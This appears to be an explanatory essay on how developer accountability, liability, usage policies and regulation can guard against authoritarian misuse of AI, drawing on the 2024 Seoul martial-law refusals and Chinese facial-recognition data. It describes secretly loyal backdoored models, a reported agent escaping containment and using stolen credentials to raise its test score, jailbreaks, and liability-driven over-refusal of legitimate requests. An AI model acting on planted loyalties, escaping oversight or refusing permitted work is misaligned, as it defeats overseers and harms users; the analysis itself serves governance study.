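# Company accountability and government regulation as safeguards against authoritarian misuse of AI

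## What counts as authoritarian misuse of AI, and who could answer for it?

Authoritarian misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI to gain or keep power over people while escaping the checks of law, elections, courts or public scrutiny. One example is a police force that tracks dissidents by matching their faces on street cameras. Another is a president who relies on software to carry out orders that officers would refuse. An army that uses an AI model to help choose targets may do great wrong, but this is not authoritarian misuse if the army answers to a legislature and courts for what it does. Power concentration is a broader term for a shift of control over a society towards a few people or one organisation. Such a shift can happen lawfully, and authoritarian misuse is one way to bring it about.

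Developers and governments could both try to prevent the misuse. Developers, the companies that train AI models, choose their customers and set terms for them. Governments can pass laws that bind every company and agency. Both have conflicts of interest. Developers earn money from the customers they would have to turn away, and nobody elected them. Governments command the police, armies and intelligence services that would have the most use for AI as a means of control.

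### Three possible misusers

The most familiar case is misuse by a foreign autocracy. Its own courts and elections do not restrain it, so any check has to come from outside, either from the companies that supply it or from their home governments, which can, for example, restrict chip exports.

A democratic government can also misuse AI, if it goes beyond the limits the law sets for it. Regulation alone is a doubtful safeguard in this case, because the same government writes the rules. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses on this problem. Forethought expects governments to use the most powerful systems in the fields where they hold exclusive powers (the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement), and notes that secrecy already limits legislators'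 oversight of those fields.

The company itself, or the handful of people who run it, could also misuse AI. A developer has its strongest models before any customer does. Forethought notes that companies and states have always needed large staffs, whose inefficiencies and objections limit what one person at the top can do, and that AI could remove this limit. It still regards government as the distinctive problem because of the state's size and monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

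The right safeguard depends on who might misuse AI. A law that lets the state direct what developers do would help against a rogue chief executive, but a rogue president could also use it. A developer's freedom to refuse customers can obstruct such a president while doing nothing to stop the developer's own chief executive.

AI helps all of them by letting fewer people control more. Watching a population once took a great many people, but software can match faces and read messages around the clock. AI also makes censorship easier, since a model can judge every post as it appears. Forethought adds that officials and soldiers sometimes refuse an unlawful order or carry it out so slowly that it fails, and that an AI system in their place may do neither. Orders also lose force as they pass through a large bureaucracy, even when nobody objects.

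Exclusive access to strong systems is another advantage. According to Forethought, a recent US executive order will give parts of the federal government privileged access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. US forces have also reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, in the raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro and for targeting in the fighting with Iran. Whatever their legality, those operations were not bids for power over Americans, but they did place a commercial model inside the institutions that such a bid would need. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fought over the terms of use.

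### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They start from the premise that anyone who seizes or holds power today, even a dictator, needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, and the paper describes three ways a small group might exploit this.

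One form of misuse involves AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state or senior commander replaces subordinates with AI systems that follow his or her instructions. Each replacement removes a person who might have refused an order, and at some point the leader commands enough force to act without anyone else's consent.

Another form of misuse is secret loyalty. Someone with access to a model's training secretly makes it loyal to them, so that it behaves normally in tests and daily use but serves their interests when an opportunity arises. The person responsible might be an executive, a lone insider or an agent of a foreign intelligence service that has penetrated the developer. Armies and ministries would then buy and install the compromised system themselves. Because developers increasingly use existing models to help build new ones, the loyalty could also pass to later models.

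The last route is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI systems far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategic planning or cyberattack, and don't share them. It doesn't require a disloyal model.

These routes call for different safeguards. A procurement officer or a legislator could in principle notice that a general staff is replacing people with software that obeys one man. Finding a planted loyalty requires inspecting how a developer trained its model, and detecting exclusive access requires knowing what a company or agency holds but has not released. Making models safer in the usual sense is not enough either. Forethought remarks that a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that does just what its user intends, would be catastrophic if it served someone staging a coup.

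All of this is a forecast. The argument assumes that people's refusal to cooperate currently restrains usurpers, and a recent case lets us examine that assumption closely.

### Refusal in Seoul, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand that martial law end. The Assembly voted to do so at 01:02 the next morning. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reconstructs what happened inside the chain of command between the declaration and the vote.

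The helicopters carrying the troops needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, including at 22:46, because the people asking would not clearly state their purpose. The helicopters arrived at 23:40. Won estimates the delay at 40 minutes, about a quarter of the time between the declaration and the vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal, and her corps sent nobody while others did. Yoon personally phoned Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, to demand help with arrests, but Hong did not provide it.

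Yoon denied at his impeachment hearing that he had told the head of the army's special warfare command to drag lawmakers out, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). The Constitutional Court found against him, quoting him as ordering troops to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). The court also held that the Assembly could vote in time only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

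That finding partly credits refusal, without measuring how much it contributed. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* instead emphasizes the lawmakers and citizens who barricaded the entrances. Not everyone in the chain of command refused, either. Won praises the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, for not arresting lawmakers or tracing the people on Yoon's list. But Cho also sent the police who sealed off the Assembly, and Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025) reports that he lost his post for it. A criminal court later sentenced him to 12 years. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, Colonel Yoon Bi-na and all six of her colleagues in the legal office objected to a search of the election commission's servers. Soldiers still entered the commission, took the phones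 of the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. The refusals caused delays and reduced the size of the force, which was enough that night.

If software had held Colonel Kim's post and granted clearance to any sender with the right credentials, the troops would have arrived sooner and faced fewer lawmakers. But software could also refuse. Kim turned the helicopters away because nobody would state a purpose, and a program can apply the same rule. Forethought favours work on "law-following AI", systems that developers train to obey the law and not merely instructions. A president who can reconfigure such a system could remove the rule without having to persuade an officer, so whether it could replace someone like Kim depends on who sets the rule and who can switch it off that night.

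In one of Yoon's later trials, the Seoul High Court held that officials need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The lower court had reasoned that presidential aides had to carry out their duties even when an instruction rested on false information. The Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence in July 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

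### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is quantitative evidence for the foreign autocracy, though it concerns an older kind of AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps China's local authorities suppress unrest, and whether their purchases in turn help the companies that make it. It matches 9,267 protests, demands and threats found in press reports from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, by quarter and by prefecture (a unit of local government). Public security agencies signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial-recognition firms.

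Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest rose. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) in unrest was associated with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. Since a booming city might have both more protests and more technology, the economists also isolated the unrest that local weather helps to predict, and their estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. This second method depends on a random division of the data, and the median estimate over 100 such divisions was 0.24, so 0.24 is the safer figure.

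To learn whether the technology worked, they could not simply compare places with and without it, because police buy it where trouble is frequent. They asked instead how strongly protest-friendly weather produced protest, depending on how much AI the local police already owned. With everything in standard deviations, the result was roughly:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

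One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather on protests by a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a one standard deviation increase in the combined stock cut it by half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places merely buy more technology and see fewer protests. Police departments that bought the systems hired fewer officers a year later and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desks instead of patrols, so software was already replacing officers to a small extent.

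The result has weaknesses. The stock of police AI, unlike the weather, does not vary by chance, and the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only two of the four versions the economists report. The event counts also rely on press coverage, which China censors, though the economists answer that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone and that their counts are close to Radio Free Asia's. They claim only that AI is one component of the state's coercive power, not that it is the main source of China's political stability.

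Their data also stop in 2020 and cover faces, not text. Language models would extend the same kind of control to what people say to one another. Forethought warns that with this extension, cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its opponents on an unprecedented scale. This is a prediction, unlike the measured result from China.

### From chip maker to agency

In one contract in this data set, signed on 29 August 2018, a supplier agreed to provide a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province with a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. The chain from AI firm to police was short in this case, but it is usually longer for a general-purpose model. A chip maker designs the processors, a developer trains the model on them, a cloud provider rents out the computers on which the model runs, and a contractor builds the model into a product, such as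 a tool for searching video or sorting case files. An agency buys the product, and one of its officers acts on the output. The contractor and the agency are both deployers, a term that covers anyone who builds a model into a product or puts it to use.

The people who know most about a particular misuse are usually at the agency carrying it out, and they tend to have the most reason to continue it. The chip maker knows its direct buyers and little else. A developer may know that a ministry is a customer without knowing what it asks the model, and Forethought points out that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of the customer's use. The contractor knows the product's purpose, but only the agency knows the names on the list.

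Companies differ in their ability to stop misuse. A chip maker can refuse further orders but can hardly recall chips it has already sold. A developer that runs its model on computers it controls can cut off a customer, but it loses that power over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Companies throughout the supply chain have a financial incentive not to refuse authoritarian customers. Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition firms produced about 49 per cent more software two years after their first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, including more software for ordinary commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. They infer the political motive from the timing of the contracts, since no contract states it. If they are right, a firm that turned these customers down would have given up later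 commercial and export growth as well as the sale itself.

### Accountability, liability and regulation

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Every part is necessary, so a developer that publishes a report to nobody in particular has explained itself but is not accountable. Liability is legal accountability, in which a court can order compensation or punishment. Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces. A developer's usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with its systems, can contain the same words as a regulation, but the developer can rewrite it at will.

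Some of these instruments, such as licences, compulsory tests and bans on types of use, apply before any harm occurs. Others, such as damages, prosecution and removal from office, come afterwards, but they can still prevent harm if people fear them.

South Korea had both kinds. Its constitution and its Martial Law Act allow martial law only in a war or a comparable crisis, require the cabinet to deliberate first, and oblige the president to notify the Assembly without delay. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon declared martial law without meeting any of these conditions. The rules alone did not stop him, but Lieutenant Colonel Ryu knew from them that the order on her desk was illegal. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and in February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection, a judgment that both he and the prosecution appealed, as Just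 Security reports. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), an appeals court on 4 December 2026 cut a separate sentence from 30 years to 23, over drone flights into North Korea that he had meant to create a pretext for martial law.

The insurrection court judged each defendant separately. It held the leader responsible for the whole enterprise, including acts he did not personally direct, and acquitted two men because the evidence did not show that they knew of the unconstitutional purpose and agreed to it. A chip maker or developer several steps removed from an abuse would raise the same defence, often truthfully. The court could try the case only because the attempt had failed. If the troops had reached the chamber before the lawmakers, Yoon might have kept control over who was held accountable, and no penalty that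 applied only after the fact would have reached him.

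## Why hold developers responsible for what others do with their systems?

A court may clear a developer that did not know the purpose of its work, as happened with two defendants in Seoul, but a developer whose model helps a government silence its critics may still bear some responsibility. The case for holding it responsible rests partly on ordinary moral judgement and partly on the policy argument that a duty on developers may prevent harm that other duties miss.

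### The moral argument

Suppose a locksmith cuts a key for a man he knows to be stalking the tenant of the flat it opens. The stalker commits the crime, but most people would blame the locksmith too. He helped, he knew, he could have refused, and he took money for it. The argument about developers has the same four premises:

1. The developer contributes causally to the misuse, because its model does part of the work.
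2. It knows what the customer is doing, or could find out with reasonable effort.
3. It can prevent or reduce the misuse at modest cost.
4. It profits from supplying the system.

If all four premises are true, the developer shares responsibility with the misuser, assuming that anyone who knowingly helps with a serious wrong, and could easily have chosen not to, bears part of the blame. Few people would dispute that assumption in the locksmith's case. The main disagreement is over how often the four premises are true of a developer.

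Profit is the weakest reason to blame a developer for misuse of its system, since a shareholder may also profit without knowing about the misuse. But profit does make it fair for the developer to pay for precautions. Lost profit should not fully excuse a developer from taking them. Refusing politically motivated police contracts would probably have been expensive for China's facial-recognition firms, but if that loss counted in full, the firms that earned most from repression would have the best excuse for continuing. The burdens that should count are those on legitimate customers, such as reduced privacy or refusals of harmless requests.

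### Why place the duty on developers?

Few companies build the strongest models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this makes them easier for regulators to monitor than the many businesses that use their systems. A precaution taken by one of these companies can reach every product that relies on its model. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* notes that most developers also deploy their models. They therefore often deal with the final customer directly.

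Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the head of AI Governance and Safety Canada, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that liability has to lie with those who best understand how the systems work, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. This argument supports holding developers responsible when the danger comes from the model itself, but it is less persuasive when the danger comes from how an agency uses the model, which the agency understands best.

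Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, gave Canadian parliamentarians a different reason, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He recommended combining transparency with liability because the government would not have to specify what companies must do. A company that expects to pay for the harm that third parties do with its system has a reason to look for that harm and be honest about it. Bengio's example of a third party was a terrorist. The incentive is weaker when a government misuses the system, because its victims may be afraid to sue or may never learn that a model selected them.

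Liability can also discourage developers from looking for misuse. If a court asks only what a developer actually knew, the developer is safer knowing little. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, avoids this problem by basing each party's degree of responsibility on what it knew or should have known.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011, set out what companies should do about harm, whether they cause it themselves or are connected to it less directly. They create no new obligations in international law, but they apply to businesses of every size, whether or not the state meets its own duties, and they go beyond compliance with national law. Under the Principles, a developer could not excuse its part in political surveillance by showing that local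 law allowed it.

The Principles distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in harm. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer searches its critics' private chats and blackmails them | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to repair it |
| It contributes to harm by another party | A developer adapts a model to help police identify peaceful protesters | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce what harm remains, and help to repair it |
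| It has not contributed, but a business relationship directly links its product to the harm | A contractor builds an ordinary model into a search tool, and police use the tool to harass journalists | Try to prevent or reduce the harm, as far as its influence and the circumstances allow |

The Principles call this influence "leverage", meaning the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, for example by acting with other companies. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would harm people's rights. If the customer or supplier is crucial to the business, the company may need more time, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner it must see change. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and accept the consequences of the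 connection.

Companies are also expected to practise human rights due diligence, which means looking for possible harm, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. Their customers remain responsible too. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has explained how the UN Guiding Principles apply to states and businesses that buy or use AI they did not develop.

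The text does not specify how much help turns a direct link into a contribution, and this threshold matters a great deal for general-purpose AI models.

### A tool made to single out a minority

A police department orders a facial-recognition tool that flags members of an ethnic minority, and a developer builds it. All four premises hold in this case. The tool can single out the minority because the developer trained it to, and the developer knows the purpose from the order. The developer could prevent the misuse by declining the job. Other customers would lose nothing, since software can match a face to a passport photograph without sorting people by ethnicity.

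Hilbert assesses responsibility at each stage of an AI system (choosing its objective, training, deployment, use and monitoring) by asking how specifically someone intended the result and how foreseeable it was. He compares designers to makers of dice. The maker of a die that can land only one way knows the result in advance, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the range of possible results. A tool trained to flag a minority is close to the first kind of die.

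Under the Guiding Principles, the developer contributes to any abuse that follows. If the police use the tool to commit a crime, the developer also comes close to complicity, which the commentary on the Principles describes as knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime.

A developer might defend filling an order by saying that a rival would have filled it, but that is a poor excuse. If it is true, refusing would have spared nobody, which is a good reason for rules that bind all suppliers at once.

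### A general model in a police ministry

Suppose a police ministry pays for an ordinary language model and uses it to summarise what citizens post online. The developer still contributes, because its model processes the posts. But an aid agency looking for flood victims would use the same function, so the purpose can't be inferred from the model's design. Under zero data retention, the developer may know only that the ministry has an account.

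A developer with millions of users can't investigate them all. The Guiding Principles let a company with very many relationships start where the risk of harm is greatest, for instance because of where a client operates. A police ministry in a country that jails critics is an obvious place to start, and the developer can ask what the ministry wants the model for before signing a contract. If the developer doesn't ask, or accepts zero data retention in order not to know, its ignorance is deliberate and should not excuse it. Zero retention alone is little evidence of that motive, since a ministry also has legitimate reasons to keep its case files away from a foreign company.

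If the developer asked how its model would be used and got a plausible answer, its responsibility is weak at first. Suppose journalists then show that the ministry is arresting people based on the summaries. The developer now knows about the arrests, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it can cut the ministry off. If it carries on as before, or sends engineers to improve the summaries, it is hard to see it as a mere link in the chain, and its responsibility becomes strong even though the model has not changed.

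### An open-weight model

The ministry might instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The developer then has no customer to question and no access to withdraw, so it can neither learn of this particular use nor stop it. It may also earn nothing from the download. Although the developer has still contributed to the use, it therefore bears little or no responsibility for it.

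The developer is still responsible for the decision to publish. Before release, it can test what the model makes easy and leave out abilities that mainly serve repression. If it published the minority-flagging tool, it would be about as responsible as if it had sold it, because the tool's purpose is built into it.

Hilbert would reduce a developer's share of liability when someone else removes the safeguards. If the developer gives adequate warnings, he would also shift responsibility for open models towards those who deploy and use them. Warnings make sense for a customer who might cause harm by accident, but they do little to restrain a police ministry that intends harm.

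Ball worries instead that any liability regime will make developers of open models pay however careful they have been, because developers of closed models can always take more precautions. In 2025 he judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but said that this could change.

### Does the misuser's own choice break the chain?

The ministry, not the developer, decides to persecute people. Under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, a later act can relieve an earlier party of liability if it counts as a "superseding cause". But according to the leading American summary of tort law, cited in *Operational Agency* (2026), a later act does not count as one if it falls within the risk that the earlier party created. Persecution is plainly within the risk of selling software that identifies members of a minority, but much less clearly within the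 risk of selling a program that summarises text, at least until the developer knows who is using it and why.

*Operational Agency* accepts that a user's malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but adds that a developer who negligently made the tool easy to exploit may still be liable as a contributor. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer who blames a user for jailbreaking the model (tricking it past its safeguards) would have to prove who the user was, that the user did jailbreak it, and possibly that the safeguards had been sufficient. This defence would be unavailable if a ministry used the product as sold, without jailbreaking it.

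Blaming the developer also does not require blaming the minister any less. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same wrong, even though damages have to be divided between them.

### Phone companies, power companies and AI developers

Ball makes a stronger objection. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. A power company is liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not for what customers do with electricity. He expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Intelligence underlies all human action, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable, and a developer liable for every foreseeable misuse would be liable for nearly everything.

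This is a good argument against making developers pay for all customer misuse, but it doesn't show that they owe no duty. Ball notes that the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated. His own proposal would protect developers from lawsuits over customer misuse only if they met the standards of government-licensed private bodies, which would audit them every year. Developers would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He also says that only a developer of frontier models could take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests.

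A developer that hosts its model can often examine customers' requests, whereas a power company can't tell from the current whether a customer is printing a newspaper or a forged ballot. But a company that reads everyone's requests to detect surveillance is itself carrying out surveillance. The comparison with electricity is closest when the developer can't see how its model is used, as with open weights or zero data retention, and it fails when the developer builds a tool to order.

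Lawsuits also have limits here. Ball describes a tort as a wrongful act that causes physical harm, loss of property or both. A person who stops posting because a ministry reads their posts may have suffered neither.

### How much must a developer foresee?

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the legal idea of foreseeable harm is hard to apply to language models, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in response to a new input. Some scholars reply that developers can foresee failures as a class. The paper accepts that this helps show a developer owed some duty, but says it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

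The difficulty of predicting a system's outputs matters less for authoritarian misuse. The ministry's summaries may be accurate, and accurate summaries make it easier for the ministry to find its critics. The developer needs to foresee what the customer will do with a working system, which requires the knowledge of the customer and the country that due diligence provides.

Dividing the fault remains hard, especially when the evidence is in the developer's files. Hilbert suggests presuming a system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so that the company has to show it took adequate care. For harms with many contributors, he points to American pollution cleanup law, which makes each contributor liable for a share unless it can show otherwise.

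### Large firms and needless refusals

Liability can fall on the wrong company. Ball notes that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up, Monica AI, built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm using Manus had harmed someone, he writes, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target, however small its part in the harm.

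Large firms might nonetheless gain from a liability regime, because they can afford lawyers and insurance that small rivals can't. Ball recalls that American liability law caused a panic in the insurance market in the 1980s, and that vaccine makers, day-care providers and even municipalities struggled to get insurance. Under the Guiding Principles, expectations vary with a company's size, but a small company that can do severe harm must still take measures proportionate to that harm. That seems right for a small firm selling surveillance tools, but burdensome for one whose general-purpose model a ministry happens to pick.

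Developers who fear lawsuits may also refuse too much. A human rights group collecting posts about police violence makes almost the same request as a police ministry looking for the people who wrote them. A developer that earns little from either has a reason to refuse both. Hilbert observes that open models can help when closed ones refuse on safety grounds, but neither he nor Ball measures how often liability would cause such refusals. A narrower duty would reduce the risk. It could cover only tools made for repression and continued supply after credible warnings, where responsibility is strongest.

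### When the company's own leaders are the misusers

If a chief executive secretly trains a model to be loyal to him, or keeps the strongest systems for his own use, the harm doesn't depend on anything a customer does. In the terms of the Guiding Principles, the company causes it, so the objections about intervening choice and general-purpose tools do not apply. A witness told the Senate of Canada that power was concentrating among those able to build frontier AI, and that power-hungry people could misuse it.

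Even Ball, who would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' conduct, would hold them liable for their own. In 2025 he imagined an OpenAI model escaping from a test and defrauding people online, and wrote that the company could and likely should face liability. Hilbert describes a similar real incident, in which an operator switched off a cybersecurity agent's safety classifiers to measure what it could do. The agent escaped its containment and, over four and a half days, used stolen credentials to get into an unaffiliated company's systems to improve its test score. The incident shows that a model can do damage while its operator is only testing it, though it didn't involve anyone trying to seize power.

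Planted loyalties and exclusive access both arise inside the firm, so a duty that begins when a product goes on sale would come too late. Ball argues for regulating frontier firms as a whole, including their internal models, research practices and procedures. He makes the case on general safety grounds, but it fits this danger well for the same reason.

A company's board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, unless he controls the board. Employees who train and test the models can refuse or report an improper instruction, as Colonel Kim and Lieutenant Colonel Ryu did in Seoul. To do so, employees need to be able to see what is happening and need protection if they speak up. As developers hand more of their own research to AI systems, fewer employees may be in a position to notice.

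Outside auditors could inspect how the company trained its models and who has access to them. Ball's private bodies would do some of this, and the government could revoke the licence of any body that ignored violations. But joining is voluntary, so a company leader with something to hide could stay out and give up only the protection from lawsuits. Compulsory audits would close that gap, and under the Guiding Principles, states are already expected to protect people from abuses by companies through law and enforcement. If the president is part of the plan, however, a regulator who answers to him would be little help, and much would depend on whether employees could take their evidence to an independent court.

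## What can a developer do to stop its systems being used for repression?

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can turn customers away, restrict their use by contract, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor accounts for misuse and end the service. It can do all this faster than a court could act. But these measures fail in different ways, so a developer that relies on only one will miss abuse that another would have caught.

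### Choosing customers and regions

Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, and its *Usage Policy* forbids customers from passing access on to regions it doesn't support. Chinese-owned companies got around this by signing up through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. It argued that Chinese law can oblige such companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

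A rule that bars customers based on who owns them is easy to apply because the developer doesn't need to know how they will use the system. It is crude for the same reason. It shuts out a Chinese games studio along with a surveillance contractor, but lets through an official who signs up as a private person and disguises his location.

Regional bans don't prevent misuse by democratic governments, because their countries are on every list of supported regions. For government customers, the companies look at institutions instead. Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how independent and democratic its oversight is (*Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, 2026). In its principles for national-security partnerships, OpenAI commits to weighing similar factors, even for US allies, and to narrowing, suspending or ending a partnership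 if the partner persistently departs from the principles. These criteria are sensible, but they assess a government as it is when it signs, and South Korea would probably have met either company's criteria a few hours before Yoon declared martial law.

Vetting also takes staff time, which is a reason to reserve it for risky customers. OpenAI used to make its customers register the applications they built on its models, but in November 2022 it replaced this requirement with automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Under the version in force since 20 November 2026, customers need OpenAI's approval for national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement uses. Intermediaries that resell direct access to its models also need approval. The earlier wording did not mention law enforcement.

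### Usage policies and contract terms

Once a developer accepts a customer, the developer's usage policy limits what the customer may do, and a customer who breaks the policy can lose access. A model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a new model, may also list unsuitable uses, but Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts.

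The five largest American suppliers differ a good deal in what they forbid. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. The table uses the April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business AI services. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* covers an earlier family of open-weight models, and Meta has a separate policy for the models it hosts.

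| Company | Watching and tracking people | Censorship and political repression | Police and government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No face databases without consent, live biometric identification in public places or social scoring | No clause on censorship; bans interference with human rights and with elections | Approval needed; case-by-case exceptions possible |
| Anthropic | No tracking of a person's location, communications or associations without consent, even from data already collected | Bans finding content to censor for a government | No decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or sentence; adapted contracts possible for some governments |
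| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | No clause on censorship; bans intimidation and deceptive claims about democratic processes | No separate clause; exceptions where public benefit outweighs harm |
| Microsoft | No ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking with personal data without valid consent | No clause on government censorship; bans using biometric data to infer political opinions, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired data | No facial recognition for US state or local police |
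| Meta (Llama 3) | No collection of sensitive personal data without the consent the law requires | No clause on censorship; bans harassment and threats | Bans military use and espionage; no clause on police |

The most important difference is whether a ban depends on local law. Meta's clause on personal data requires only the consents that "applicable laws" demand, so a government that abolishes the consent requirement also removes Meta's limit. Google and Anthropic require the consent of the person being watched, which a police ministry is unlikely to get from its critics. If the ministry described earlier, which uses a language model to summarise citizens' online posts, is following individuals, Anthropic's clause on tracking online activity clearly covers this use, as does Google's shorter one. Under Meta's Llama 3 terms, whether the use is banned could depend on the country's own data-protection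 law.

Microsoft takes an intermediate position on software that infers sensitive facts about people. It allows police, courts and other government bodies to use such software if the use is lawful and they answer to judges in a country with a fair and independent judiciary. Microsoft would have to decide which countries still meet that condition.

Exceptions to a developer's bans can matter as much as the bans. Anthropic may let selected government bodies analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on censorship and domestic surveillance. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, this arrangement covered only models on a lower tier of the company's risk scale. OpenAI's principles come closest to prohibiting authoritarian misuse as such. They rule out support for uses that get around elections, audits or legal limits on public authority, or that retaliate against people for lawfully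 exercising their rights. But OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, and governments can authorise much of their own monitoring.

Such clauses affect customers who intend to keep to their contracts. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, citing the news site Semafor, reports that in 2025 US law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions. But a customer who is willing to lie faces little risk unless the developer notices the breach.

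### Training the model to refuse

A developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests by giving it examples and rewarding it when it refuses. These refusals still work when nobody at the company is monitoring how the model is used, for instance when a contract forbids the developer to keep records.

A case that OpenAI reported in February 2026 illustrates both the value and the limits of a developer's safeguards. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI also learned from the account about efforts to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad, including by impersonating US immigration officials, and it banned the user.

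A model can refuse a request that states a repressive purpose, but much of the work of repression consists of ordinary office tasks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social-media monitoring tool, and another who wanted help writing a proposal. Refusing to write any project plans would block legitimate users too, and a careful user can split a revealing request into parts that each look harmless.

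Developers also decide how often a model refuses requests from particular customers. Anthropic said in June 2025 that the models it built for US national-security agencies refuse less often when working with classified information. That is reasonable for an analyst whose job is to read secret reports about weapons, but it also means that somebody can change what a model refuses.

### Monitoring and banning accounts

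Companies that host their models scan requests for signs of abuse. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation.

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of the misuse a developer can find by monitoring its systems. GZERO Media's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* reports that in February 2025 the company disclosed a Chinese tool it named Peer Review, which gathered anti-Chinese posts from social media in real time. The operators claimed that the tool was for Chinese security forces. OpenAI noticed them because they had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so OpenAI could not disable it by banning the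 operators.

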